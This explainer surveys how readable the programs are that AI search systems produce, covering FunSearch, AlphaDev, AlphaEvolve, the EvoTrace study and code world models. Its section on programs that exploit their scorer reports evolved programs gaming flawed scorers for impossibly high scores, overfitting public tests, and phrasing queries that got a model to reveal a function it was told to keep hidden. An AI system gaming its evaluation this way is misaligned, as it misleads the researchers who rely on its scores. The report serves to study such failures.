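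Better bounds come from admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into much larger ones. Like a cap set, an admissible set consists of vectors of 0s, 1s and 2s. Its vectors all have the same number of nonzero entries, but each has them in a different combination of positions. Any three vectors must have a position where their values are 0, 1, 2 or 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2. A full-size set has one vector for every possible combination of positions, so a full-size set with 12 positions and 7 nonzero entries has 792 vectors.

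FunSearch found a full-size set of this kind, which raised the best lower bound on the capacity from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Part of its priority function, rearranged slightly and with clearer names, does this:

```python
for i, x in enumerate(v):
    group = i % 4
    if x == 1:
        score -= 0.9 ** group
        if v[i - 4] == 1:
            score -= 0.98 ** (30 - group)
```

The loop goes through the 12 positions, where `i` is the position and `x` is the entry there. The first condition subtracts a penalty for every 1, and the penalty depends on `group`, the remainder when `i` is divided by 4. Positions 0, 4 and 8 all have remainder 0, so they have the same penalty. The second condition subtracts more if the entry four places earlier is also a 1. Python wraps around when a position is negative, so four places before position 0 is position 8. The entries at 0, 4 and 8 are therefore only compared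 with each other.

Rotating these three entries therefore doesn't change the score. If two vectors are otherwise identical, one with 1, 0 and 2 in positions 0, 4 and 8 scores the same as one with 2, 1 and 0 there. The same goes for the other three groups of positions. The researchers saw this in the code and then checked the set itself, because the skeleton could still have included one rotated copy of a vector and skipped another. They found that the whole set has this symmetry.

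The FunSearch researchers produced their published example by using FunSearch to evolve an earlier function further, with a small penalty for every vector outside the set that scored higher than some member of it. They reasoned that a function is easier to interpret if its scores describe the set closely, leaving less for the skeleton to do. The resulting function was longer than the original, but they found its regularities easier to see.

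The researchers then built the symmetry into a new skeleton that considers only symmetric sets. It describes each group of three entries by one of seven patterns and generates the rotated copies automatically. They proved that the result is always admissible if the patterns meet certain conditions. With 24 positions, this shrinks the search from about 282 billion vectors of 0s, 1s and 2s to 5.8 million sequences of eight patterns.

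With the new skeleton, FunSearch found a full-size set of 3,003 vectors with 15 positions and a partial set of 237,984 vectors with 24 positions. The partial set raised the lower bound to 2.2202, which is 0.0022 above the previous record. About four fifths of that gain came after the researchers had read the code. The improvement was the largest in 20 years, but the lower bound is still far below the best upper bound, 2.756.

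### Rules for packing bins

Bin packing means fitting items of different sizes into as few bins as possible. In the version that Romera-Paredes and colleagues studied, items arrive one at a time, and a program must place each one before seeing the next. The usual rules are first fit, which puts an item in the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which puts it in the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved the function that scores the bins.

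On one set of bin-packing benchmarks, the bins hold 150 units and the items range from 20 to 100. With 1,000 items, best fit used 4.94% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's rule used 2.47% more. The difference was smaller with 120 items, where best fit used 5.81% more and FunSearch's rule used 5.30% more.

The best rule on these benchmarks scores a bin in eleven steps, using only the space that would remain after the item goes in. The score is 4 if at most 2 units would remain, and falls to 3, 2 and then 1 as the remainder grows to 7. It is between 0.9 and 0.98 for remainders from 8 to 21, and 0.99 above 21. An empty bin would always have more than 21 units left, so the program never has to choose a bin that scores below 0.99. A person can therefore replace all eleven steps with one instruction: put the item where it would leave at most 7 units, preferring tighter fits, and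 otherwise in the first bin where it would leave more than 21.

The reason is also easy to see. No item is smaller than 20, so a gap of 18 or 19 can never be filled, and best fit often leaves such gaps. But this also makes the rule specific to these benchmarks. If the smallest item were 5 units, a gap of 10 would be usable, and the numbers 7 and 21 would make little sense.

The main paper prints a different rule, about seven lines long, with comments that the researchers added. In one comment, they correctly note that the rule penalizes the best-fit bin if the fit isn't tight, but the penalty applies only to that bin. For example, if an item of size 40 arrives when two bins have 58 and 59 units left and the others are empty, best fit would put it in the first bin and leave 18 units. The FunSearch rule gives the first bin a score of −106,736, the second −121 and an empty one −15,500, so it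 uses the second bin and leaves 19. The researchers say that this strategy avoids leaving small gaps, which is true when only one partly filled bin has room for the item, but not in this example. Readers can find such exceptions because the code is short enough to work through by hand.

Other rules are harder to explain. For items whose sizes follow a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve that is common in scheduling problems, the best rule used 0.03% more bins than the minimum for 100,000 items, compared with 3.79% for best fit. This rule is also very short, but its last step subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score. The supplement gives the rule but no explanation of why this step helps.

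### AlphaDev: sorting as a game

AlphaDev writes much lower-level code than FunSearch does. It writes assembly code, the instructions that a processor carries out, such as copying a value from one storage slot to another or comparing two values. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes how AlphaDev found faster ways to sort a few numbers, a step that larger sorting programs repeat constantly.

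AlphaDev builds programs by playing a single-player game. It starts with an empty program, and each move adds one instruction. After each move, the game runs the program on test sequences and rewards AlphaDev for correct outputs and for code that is short or fast. AlphaDev extends AlphaZero, in which a neural network guides a search through possible moves. Unlike FunSearch, it uses no language model trained on human code, so it has no particular tendency to write the way people do.

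The human benchmarks for a fixed number of inputs were sorting networks, which always make the same comparisons in the same order. The programs in the last three rows of the table below also handle shorter sequences.

| Task | Instructions, human benchmark | Instructions, AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 numbers | 18 | 17 |
| Sort 4 numbers | 28 | 28 |
| Sort 5 numbers | 46 | 42 |
| Sort up to 3 numbers | 33 | 21 |
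| Sort up to 4 numbers | 66 | 37 |
| Sort up to 5 numbers | 115 | 63 |

One of the savings comes from what Mankowitz and colleagues call the swap move. Call the three inputs A, B and C. The standard network first puts B and C in order, so that B ≤ C, and then computes three outputs:

```
first  = min(A, B, C)
second = max(min(A, C), B)
third  = max(A, C)
```

AlphaDev's program computes `min(A, B)` for the first output and saves an instruction. This is correct because C is never smaller than B, so leaving it out can't change the minimum. Since B ≤ C, there are only three possible orders, and the outputs are right in all of them:

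| Order | min(A, B) | max(min(A, C), B) | max(A, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ≤ B ≤ C | A | B | C |
| B ≤ A ≤ C | B | A | C |
| B ≤ C ≤ A | B | C | A |

The shortcut fails without the earlier comparison. If A, B and C are 3, 2 and 1, the three formulas give 2, 2 and 3, and the 1 is lost. A programmer who didn't know about the comparison and copied these instructions into another program could introduce a bug.

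The copy move applies the same idea to four values inside a network that sorts eight numbers. The original computes max(B, min(A, C, D)). Earlier comparisons guarantee that D is at least min(A, C), so AlphaDev's version drops D and computes max(B, min(A, C)). Both moves follow the general rule that a minimum can leave out any value that earlier steps have shown to be no smaller than the minimum of the others. Mankowitz and colleagues say that the pattern behind the swap move occurs in sorting networks of many sizes.

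AlphaDev also organized its program for sorting up to four numbers differently from the human benchmark. The benchmark checks how many numbers there are and calls a separate sorting network for each case. For three or four numbers, AlphaDev's program always sorts the first three. If there is a fourth, it then runs a simplified routine that only has to put that number in its place. When AlphaDev optimized for measured speed, its program for this task was about 5% faster than the benchmark.

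The LLVM project's standard C++ library, which several million people use, adopted the programs for sorting three, four and five numbers. According to *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, a forum copy of DeepMind's announcement, this made the library's sorting up to 70% faster for short sequences and about 1.7% faster for ones with more than 250,000 elements. Removing one instruction out of 18 shortens a program by less than 6%, so most of a 70% gain must have another cause. The library's old routines may have been slower than the benchmarks in the paper.

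People can trust some of these programs without understanding them. Tests can cover every case for a program that sorts three numbers, because the numbers can arrive in only 6 orders, or 13 if some may be equal. A computer can also quickly check all 512 vectors of a cap set for lines. Being able to read the packing rules matters more, because they have to handle sequences of items that no one has tested.

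### How much people learned

The symmetry in the admissible sets is the strongest example of people learning from the code. The researchers stated it in general terms, proved a theorem about it, and used it to find sets that FunSearch hadn't reached before. The reflections helped them describe part of one cap set clearly and link it to Hill's cap set, but led to no further records. Mankowitz and colleagues explained the two sorting moves well enough for a programmer to use them elsewhere, but all their examples come from AlphaDev's own programs.

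People may not have needed FunSearch's code to find the symmetry. Mathematicians often look for symmetric solutions because assuming symmetry narrows the search, so someone could have tried this symmetry without seeing the program. The previous record holder, Fred Tyrrell, had also narrowed the search by hand in 2022. He used a SAT solver, a general tool that searches for values satisfying a list of logical conditions, and added restrictions based on smaller examples and "a healthy dose of educated guesswork".

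In Romera-Paredes and colleagues' comparison, the solver alone found a full-size set with 9 positions but not with 10, and with Tyrrell's restrictions it found one with 11. FunSearch found one with 12 positions unaided and one with 15 when given the symmetry. They don't report giving the solver the symmetry too, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement from 12 to 15 came from FunSearch and how much from the symmetry. Some evidence suggests that FunSearch is good at finding symmetric solutions unaided. Fewer than 1% of the full-size sets with 12 positions and 7 nonzero entries have the symmetry, but of five FunSearch runs, three found a full-size set, and all three found a symmetric one.

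Many other results work but haven't been explained, including the function behind the record bound of 2.2202. For example, the researchers don't explain what the line `result -= (0.02 ** el[i]) * (el[i] - el[i - 8])` does, where `el` is the vector. The idea that made this record possible is in the skeleton, which they wrote themselves.

FunSearch also improved several bounds on two related problems. One is the Shannon capacity of a graph, which measures how much information a noisy channel can carry without errors. For a cycle of 11 nodes, FunSearch found a set of 754 elements, where the previous best had 748. For a cycle of 9 nodes, one program of a few lines matches the best known results in five dimensions. It mainly adds up the coordinates with weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, then takes the remainder after dividing by 9. These steps are easy to follow, but the researchers don't say why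 they give such good sets, and suggest that mathematicians analyze the program further.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch's programs tend to be interpretable, by which they mean compared with a list of numbers. This is an easy standard to meet, since the record cap set written out is a list of 4,096 digits. They also made the functions in the supplement more readable by removing unused lines, renaming variables and adding comments. They were unusually well prepared to understand the programs, as one of them, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, had helped to prove the upper bound of 2.756. The successes therefore show what experts can learn from short programs in their own field when they have time to experiment, but provide little evidence about other readers.

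### What came after

FunSearch and AlphaDev are now mainly of historical interest. By mid-2026, AI systems were making progress on major open problems in mathematics, often with proofs instead of programs. Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, notes that FunSearch-style program search differs from most current uses of language models, but he still uses it as his example because the model's contribution is easier to see.

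In 2025, DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, and other developers have since released similar open-source systems, such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. AlphaEvolve isn't limited to Python, so it can work on the kind of low-level code that AlphaDev wrote. It needs thousands of language model samples, compared with millions for FunSearch. It evolves entire files of up to hundreds of lines, so people have much more to read.

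## What do programs look like after a long evolutionary search?

An AlphaEvolve user writes a problem description, a first program and a scorer. The system then runs a search much like FunSearch's, but it can rewrite the whole file and spend hours scoring a single program.

The programs' purpose has changed, which matters more to a reader than their length. For most of the 67 mathematical problems they tried, Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a program that searches for a solution, whereas FunSearch's programs had built one directly.

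### Searching for one object

In what Georgiev and colleagues call search mode, each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to find the best object it can, such as a set of points or a packing of shapes. The program's score is the score of that object. They chose this method because calls to a language model are slow and expensive, and a call that writes a search procedure can lead to millions of cheap attempts instead of the single attempt from a call that writes one object.

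Each new program starts from the best object found so far and is scored on how much it improves that object. Programs that search broadly tend to score well early on, while programs that make fine adjustments tend to score well later. As a result, several different programs often produce the final object in sequence. Someone who reads the last program may find only a routine that moves points by tiny amounts, and learn little about why the points are roughly where they are.

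Georgiev and colleagues write that programs evolved in search mode "can not easily be interpreted", and they study the mathematical objects the programs find instead. In one case, they thought they knew exactly which pairs of numbers make a certain inequality about polynomials true, but AlphaEvolve's results suggested that more pairs work. Looking at the polynomials it had found, they saw that they had overlooked the problem's condition that the roots must add up to zero. They proposed two new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved, and none of this required understanding the search program.

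The objects aren't always readable either. AlphaEvolve's best answer to another problem is a function made of 50,000 steps, which Georgiev and colleagues describe as highly irregular and difficult to plot.

### Programs that work for every size

In what Georgiev and colleagues call generalizer mode, a program has to solve the problem for any size n, and its score is an average over many sizes. This favors programs that contain a general rule. Their clearest example is a classic puzzle about how far a stack of n identical blocks can lean over the edge of a table. They gave AlphaEvolve the scoring function while hiding much of the context. After one or two rounds it had a correct program, and the next round produced a simpler one. Slightly condensed, it is:

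```python
def get_positions(n):
    H = [0.0] * (n + 1)
    for j in range(1, n + 1):
        H[j] = H[j-1] + 1.0 / j
    q = [0.5 * (H[n] - H[n-k-1]) - 0.5 - 2 * TOL for k in range(n)]
    return [x + 0.5 for x in q]
```

`H[j]` is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j. Ignoring `TOL`, the function returns 1/6, 5/12 and 11/12 for three blocks, so the top block reaches 11/12 of its width past the edge. Many mathematicians would recognize the rule at once.

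The program subtracts 0.5 from every value and adds it back on the next line, which has no effect. It also moves every block back by twice `TOL`, a tiny number, because the scorer rejects a stack that is exactly at its tipping point. A reader can't explain `TOL` without also reading the scorer.

A program can also work only on the input sizes it was tested on. One problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that cover an n × n grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. For n = 36, an easy method takes 70 tiles and the best takes 45. Georgiev and colleagues scored programs only on grids whose size is a perfect square, like 36. AlphaEvolve found the optimal tiling for all of these sizes, but one program that did so performed inconsistently on other sizes. Some runs reached the right answer without a principle that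 explained why it worked.

Georgiev and colleagues found that showing AlphaEvolve less data helped when they wanted interpretable programs. They let it see its best solutions only for small values of n, which seemed to encourage more fundamental ideas. They don't report how often this worked.

Asking for readability can lower the score. The Kakeya needle problem asks how to arrange thin triangles pointing in different directions so that they cover as little area as possible. In search mode, AlphaEvolve quickly beat a known construction by the mathematician Uri Keich for particular numbers of triangles. When the researchers asked for concise, human-readable programs that work for any number, the results were worse than Keich's. The programs improved after the researchers suggested his construction as a starting point, so a person supplied much of the idea in the readable version.

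### What changes during a run

Researchers have to examine the whole search to learn how such programs develop. *CodeEvolve* (2025) lists the fact that AlphaEvolve's code isn't public as an obstacle to reproducing AlphaEvolve's results. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) therefore studies four open systems: OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve. Its dataset, EvoTrace, contains 121 runs with 10,672 different programs, covering 16 tasks and five language models. Six tasks are mathematical problems in Python, and ten are C++ problems from programming contests that award points for good solutions.

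In the mathematical runs, the best program at the end typically had 1.33 times as many lines as the starting program and 1.70 times as many numeric constants. The contest programs were already long at the start and stayed about the same length. The growth in the mathematical programs is modest, but each run lasted only 100 rounds. AlphaEvolve typically uses thousands of samples from its language models, and we can't tell from these runs how much programs grow in a search that long.

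Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model sort every change into one or more of nine types. It chose exactly the same labels as a person in 74.5% of 200 test cases. The most common type was tuning, which changes a number but not the method. Changes that replaced a core part of the method were less common but had 1.55 times the odds of raising the score.

One of their examples shows what tuning does to the text of a program. The task is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. The program uses simulated annealing, a search that often accepts bad moves at first and rarely does so later, as a "temperature" falls. One version has this line:

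```python
cooling_rate = 0.99992  # slightly slower cooling
```

The next version has this one:

```python
cooling_rate = 0.99993  # slightly slower cooling (compensate more steps)
```

Each comment explains a change from the previous version. A reader who has only the final file can tell that the cooling is slower than it used to be, but not why the rate is 0.99993 instead of 0.9999.

The search also restores code it has deleted. In a run on the same problem, the cooling rate changed from 0.99992 to 0.99988, returned to 0.99992 a few rounds later, then disappeared and returned again. In a typical run, about 30% of the added lines brought back something deleted earlier. According to the appendix by Pelleriti and colleagues, this figure also counts lines in which only the numbers differ and changes to comments or spacing. The share of exact repeats must therefore be lower, although they describe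 the restored lines as identical to the deleted ones.

After a search like this, a line may be in a program only because the last change happened to restore it, whereas programmers usually assume that a line is there for a reason. Pelleriti and colleagues' software can delete part of a program and run the scorer again, which would reveal code that no longer does anything. They don't report results from that test, so it isn't clear how much of the extra length is leftover code.

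However, a winning program typically descends from the starting program in only six steps for the mathematical tasks and four for the contests. Most of the other programs in a run are dead ends. A reader with the full record can review this handful of changes and see how each one affected the score.

### How much of the gain is tuning

Pelleriti and colleagues also tested how much tuning constants alone could improve programs. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs and had a language model pick up to eight constants in each, with a plausible range for every constant. A standard optimization method then tried 24 combinations of values without changing the rest of the code. Of the 36 programs, 22 improved, 8 stayed the same and 6 got worse.

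For 13 of the 15 programs compared, the tuned score matched or beat the best score that the evolutionary search had reached by the end of the run. In the most extreme case, the full run reached 0.521 and the tuned program from the middle scored 0.886. The sample is small, but it suggests that the later rounds of a mathematical run often do little that a routine optimizer couldn't. It doesn't suggest that tuning could replace the whole search, because the earlier rounds had already found the method that the tuned programs use.

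If an optimizer that uses little compute can set a number like 0.99993 as well as the evolutionary search did, the number probably has no idea behind it, and readers can concentrate on the method. The experiment also made the programs easier to read as a side effect, because the software moved the chosen constants into a block of named settings at the top of the file.

In another test, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 prompts that had each led to a new best score in a run and gave each one to a language model ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran, but they were almost never the same as the original and typically scored 76% as high. Many details of a winning program are therefore accidents of one attempt, and a reader will often find no reason for them.

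### Programs that exploit their scorer

Some of the constants can be explained by the tests. The contest problems come with public tests, which the systems used during the search, and private ones, which the contest uses for its final ranking. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 runs on the private tests. The private score rose along with the public one in nine runs, fell in nine, and didn't change in the other 12. Most falls were small, but three were more than 200 rating points. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though its public score had improved.

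A program can also score well by exploiting a mistake in the scorer. Georgiev and colleagues saw this several times. In their first experiment, they asked AlphaEvolve for a mathematical function and estimated its score by numerical integration, which samples the function at certain points. AlphaEvolve kept finding very irregular functions that made the estimate badly wrong and earned impossibly high scores.

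The mistake can be subtle, as in another case involving AlphaEvolve. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined in pairs, and the problem was to find how few triangles a graph can have when a given share of its pairs are joined. AlphaEvolve had to produce 100 graphs, each of which gave one point on a chart of triangles against joined pairs. The scorer connected the points on the chart with straight lines and measured the area underneath, and a smaller area scored better.

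The true minimum, though, follows a curve that bulges above the straight lines. If half of all pairs are joined, a graph can avoid triangles entirely. If two thirds are joined, at least 22.2% of all groups of three points must form triangles. No graph can reach the values on a straight line between these two cases. At 60% of pairs joined, the line gives 13.3%, but the real minimum is about 14.2%. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of these bulges as possible, and its total area came out smaller than the best possible answer.

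Georgiev and colleagues noticed the mistake because mathematicians had already solved the problem, so they knew the score was too good. They replaced the scorer's straight lines with a bound that is always valid, and AlphaEvolve then converged on the correct curve. For an unsolved problem, a slightly better score would look like a discovery. Reading the program might not help much, since every graph it produced was genuine and the error was in the scorer.

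In a third experiment, the evolved programs had to identify a hidden function by putting simple questions to a cheap language model that had been given the function and told not to reveal it. The best programs phrased their questions so that the model's reply revealed the function anyway, for instance by beginning "Deciding whether the function 1/(x+6) is periodic". A reader could probably have spotted this trick, because the questions were in English. The researchers fixed it by allowing only "yes" or "no" as replies.

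Finding a scorer that people can trust may take longer than the search. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a paper on how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that led the system to valid solutions.

### Keeping programs short

Program growth was already a problem in genetic programming, which John Koza helped establish around 1990. This method evolves programs by changing and swapping random pieces of code. Programs often kept growing after their scores had stopped improving, which users called "bloat". One explanation is that random changes usually damage a program but do no harm in useless code, so programs padded with it are more likely to survive. A common remedy was to lower the scores of longer programs. Language models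 don't change code at random, which may be one reason the growth in EvoTrace was modest.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of what a length penalty does to programs from AlphaEvolve or its successors. If a scorer subtracts 0.001 for every line, a change that adds 20 lines must raise the score by more than 0.02, which would keep out a lot of clutter. But in one of Pelleriti and colleagues' examples, a new cooling rate raised the score by 0.0153 without adding a line, so the penalty wouldn't affect it. A length penalty can limit leftover code but not unexplained constants, and tuning constants is the most common kind of change.

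*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve and similar systems can also use program length and complexity to keep their stored programs varied. One method, MAP-Elites, sorts programs into bins by features like these and keeps the best in each bin, so a short program is compared only with other short ones. A person could compare the best programs of different lengths and decide whether the extra code is worth the extra score.

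Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve search for programs that spread points over a sphere so that the closest two are as far apart as possible. The programs often handled particular small numbers of points case by case and then ran an optimization procedure, which could become "obscure or long" when the researchers allowed more time. Hinting at shorter procedures in the prompt, or setting a shorter time limit, reduced this, although they give no measurements.

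Georgiev and colleagues asked for fast, short and readable programs for a related problem, about electric charges on a sphere. Most of the resulting programs placed the charges with a simple rule and then improved their positions with a few steps of optimization. The steps are easy to follow, but Georgiev and colleagues note that it is hard to analyze how such a program behaves as the number of charges grows, because the outcome depends on where the optimization ends up.

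## How readable are world models written as code by language models?

A program can also describe how an environment behaves. For example, it can compute a game's next state from the current state and a player's move. Researchers call such a program a world model written as code. An agent can use it to try out moves before making them.

World models are often neural networks, and nobody can read the rules of a game from a network's numbers. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems in which a language model makes each prediction itself from systems in which it writes code that makes the predictions, and people can inspect that code.

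The name "code world model" is confusing because researchers also use it for other things. Meta's *CWM* (2025) is a neural network with 32 billion parameters. Meta trained it partly on recordings of Python programs as they ran, including the values of the variables after each line. It predicts how programs behave, but it isn't a readable program itself. Chen, Lin and Zhang's *Code World Model* (2026) uses the name for a system in which a coding agent keeps track of a virtual world in code and a video model draws it.

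### Writing, testing and repairing a model

Suppose a player moves around a grid with walls, and a language model starts with this program:

```python
def step(state, action):
    x, y = state["player"]
    if action == "right":
        x += 1
    return {**state, "player": (x, y)}
```

The system runs the program on recorded play. In one recorded step, the player is at (3, 0), tries to move right and stays put because there is a wall at (4, 0). The program predicts (4, 0). The system sends the mistake back to the language model, which might change the condition to:

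```python
if action == "right" and (x + 1, y) not in state["walls"]:
```

The system keeps revising the program until it reproduces every recorded step or the attempts run out. A planner then uses the finished program to simulate many sequences of moves and picks one that turns out well.

The language model could also have written `if action == "right" and x != 3:`. This fits the recorded step equally well, but it stops the player at x = 3 in every row, even where there is no wall. The tests catch the error only if the record includes the player moving right from x = 3 in a row with no wall there. A person who reads the line will probably suspect it at once. Readability is most useful in cases like this, where the program passes every test but its rule is wrong.

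### What the systems produce and how they check it

Later work has followed the approach of WorldCoder, which Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis introduced in 2024. Ellis was also the lead author of the DreamCoder papers. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) applied a similar iterative method to board and card games in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, and Bai, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied one to text-based environments in *PatchWorld*. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) have people declare the rules instead of having the system infer them from recorded play.

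| System | What the language model works from | What it writes | How the system checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCoder | Recorded play | One program for states, transitions and rewards | Comparison with recorded steps |
| Lehrach and colleagues | Rules in English and five recorded games | Functions for legal moves, transitions, observations and rewards | Tests generated from the recorded games |
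| PatchWorld | Logs of actions and text observations | Five functions that track what is probably true | Replay of the logs, including episodes kept aside |
| Schwoebel and colleagues | Rules that people declare in plain language | One transition function | Syntax, trial runs, declared constraints and an optional review by another model |

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that once WorldCoder has written its program, it can predict what happens by running the Python code, without further language model calls. The predictions therefore take little compute, and the program contains everything that determines them.

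The programs are also easier to approach than DreamCoder's libraries. They are ordinary Python with descriptive names, and as in the 2015 handwriting model, people define the outline in advance and the learner fills it in. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), a follow-up on game programs, lists the functions that each program must contain, such as `get_legal_actions` and `get_rewards`, so a reader who wants to check the scoring knows where to look in any game.

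PatchWorld also has a fixed outline, but it leaves more for the reader to work out. Its environments show only part of their state. A kitchen description may mention a closed drawer without listing its contents, and the word game Wordle never reveals the target word. The program therefore keeps a record of what is probably true, such as the list of words still possible, and one function updates this record after each action. Bai and colleagues don't prescribe the record's form, so a reader has to learn a new one for each environment.

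### What passing the tests leaves open

In the five games where players can see everything, Lehrach and colleagues' programs agreed with the true rules on at least 99.9% of 10,000 test steps per game, after an average of 2 to 17 language model calls. One of these games was a chess variant that the researchers had made up, so the language model couldn't have seen its code before.

A program can predict recorded moves with high accuracy and still be missing a rule. Suppose a rule matters in one move out of 1,000, and the recorded games contain 200 moves. If the moves are independent, the chance that none of them involves the rule is 0.999^200, or about 82%, so a program missing only this rule will usually pass every test.

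*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) withholds one of a game's rules from the language model that writes the program. If the rule rarely applies but matters a lot when it does, the program can match the recorded steps and still lead the planner to lose. This happened with three families of language models, though the evidence for two of them comes from only a few runs. The paper acknowledges that its rare rules were designed to cause this gap and that most omitted rules may not. Another experiment withheld a rule about what players can see in a version of tic-tac-toe. The program updated the board correctly but misrepresented what each player knew.

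Someone who knows the full rules could find a gap like this by looking for the code that implements each rule. This is harder than spotting a suspicious line, because nothing in the program marks the missing rule. If nobody has written down the environment's rules, a reader has no list to compare the program with.

Bai and colleagues address a related problem, that many programs can fit the same logs. Some only reproduce the recorded steps, while others contain rules that carry over to new situations. PatchWorld accepts a repair only if the program does better on episodes that the language model didn't use to write the repair. This test would probably reject `x != 3` in the grid example, as long as some of those episodes contain walls in other places.

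Calling a program "verified" can also overstate what the checks establish. Schwoebel and colleagues accept a program if it runs, keeps to the declared constraints in trial runs and, optionally, passes a critique by another model. One of their test worlds is a hospital triage system in which patients wait in queues and may get worse. A constraint could require that no queue have a negative length, but a program that left out patients getting worse would still satisfy it.

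Schwoebel and colleagues acknowledge that acceptance doesn't prove that a program matches the true rules. They describe a small language model, with 3 billion parameters, whose programs all passed the checks although none handled every case correctly. Code had a clear advantage in their main comparison, where the programs were better. Accepted programs stayed exactly right for 20 steps in all 24 trials, while a language model that predicted each step itself made at least one error in every trial. A predictor that is right 95% of the time at each step has a 36% chance of getting 20 steps right in a row. Six of the eleven authors work at Quome, the company behind the framework they tested.

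Readers also can't reliably tell whether a program works from how closely it resembles good code. In *Agent2World*, Hu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had language models write models of environments in PDDL, a language for planning problems, and compared them with reference versions. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote its answer in one go, the text was 82.8% similar to the reference on average, but only 45.5% of the world models passed a basic validity check. A version that used several agents to research, write and test each world model scored 81.0% on similarity and 93.1% on validity.

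### Where one large program breaks down

Lehrach and colleagues' method failed on gin rummy, a card game with a complicated scoring phase. After 500 language model calls, the program got only 78% of the training steps and 75% of the test steps right, according to the paper's table of results, though its text gives 84% and 79%. In matches against an opponent that used the true rules, the agent forfeited 94% of games because it couldn't produce a legal move.

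They suspect the scoring phase caused the trouble, since players lay down combinations, count their leftover cards and check for an exception called an undercut. A person who plays gin rummy could go straight to this part of the code and compare it with the rules. This code is a good candidate for human repair, because the automatic loop had used up its attempts and people already understand the game.

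The number of rules probably matters as well as their complexity, because the code has to handle every pair of rules that can affect the same thing, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of rules. For example, 4 rules form 6 pairs, 8 form 28, and 16 form 120.

The method can still work when many rules interact, as they do in chess. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the language model Lehrach and colleagues used, wrote an accurate program for their chess variant in about five calls. It could use test results to fix its mistakes, and it had surely seen a lot of ordinary chess code.

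Atari games are harder, because objects move at changing speeds and affect each other on contact. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang et al., 2025) applied WorldCoder to Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player climbs ladders, jumps over skulls and collects a key. WorldCoder produced a program of fewer than 100 lines, which a person could read in a few minutes. But the program modeled the game badly, letting the player fly around the map and fire bullets, which don't exist in the game.

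### Many small rules instead

Piriyakulkij and colleagues, who include Tang and Ellis, responded by having a language model write hundreds of small rules. Each rule predicts one feature of one type of object, such as the player's horizontal speed. Slightly condensed, one of their rules is:

```python
def alter_player_objects(objects, action):
    if action == 'NOOP':
        for player in objects.get('player'):
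            for belt in objects.get('conveyer_belt'):
                if player.touches(belt, side=3, percent=0.6):
                    player.velocity_x = -1
                    break
    return objects
```

`NOOP` means that the player isn't pressing anything. Under this rule, a player who stands on a conveyor belt without pressing anything drifts left. The rule is much easier to read than DreamCoder's `unfold_list`, but the reader may still wonder why the contact has to reach 60%, since similar rules use 30% or 100%.

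People supplied much of this clarity. The rule can mention a conveyor belt because an existing tool turns each frame into a list of labeled objects, and the researchers repaired that tool by hand for each game. They also wrote the `touches` function themselves. Poor labels make the rules less clear. For instance, the researchers' instructions to the language model include an example in which the player touches both a ladder and an "unknown" object.

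In the same example, the system deliberately collects competing explanations. The player's vertical speed changes to −4, and the suggested reasons include contact with the ladder and contact with the unknown object. The language model turns each reason into a rule. Both rules are short and clear, but at least one may be false.

To sort them out, PoE-World gives each rule a weight and adjusts the weights until the recorded steps are as probable as possible under the combined rules. It then removes every rule whose weight is below 0.01. The prediction combines the remaining rules with this formula, where ∝ means "proportional to":

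```
P(outcome) ∝ P₁(outcome)^w₁ × P₂(outcome)^w₂ × P₃(outcome)^w₃ × …
```

P₁ is the probability the first rule assigns to the outcome, and w₁ is that rule's weight. A rule that doesn't apply assigns every outcome the same probability, so it doesn't affect the result.

The final models for Montezuma's Revenge have more than 4,000 lines. The printed rules are about ten lines each, which suggests around 400 rules. Reading them at one minute each would take a person almost seven hours.

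PoE-World's model is more than 40 times as long as WorldCoder's, and it describes the game better. On 1,000 random frames, it predicted the whole next frame correctly 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder's. It predicted individual features of moving objects correctly 76% of the time, compared with 58%. With PoE-World's model, the planner collected the key in 5 of 9 attempts, while WorldCoder's model never led to a positive score. These results don't show that the extra length is necessary, and a person might write a shorter program that does equally well.

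### What the weights hide

A small example shows how weights affect readability. Suppose a player presses the right arrow and can either move right or stay put. Under rule A, the arrow moves the player right, and this outcome has a probability of 0.9. Under rule B, walls block movement, and moving right has a probability of 0.1. The system multiplies the two rules' probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to add up to 1.

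| Outcome | Rule A | Rule B | Both weights 1 | Weight 2 on rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009 |
| Stay put | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081 |
| Chance of moving right | | | 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5 | 0.009 / 0.09 = 0.1 |

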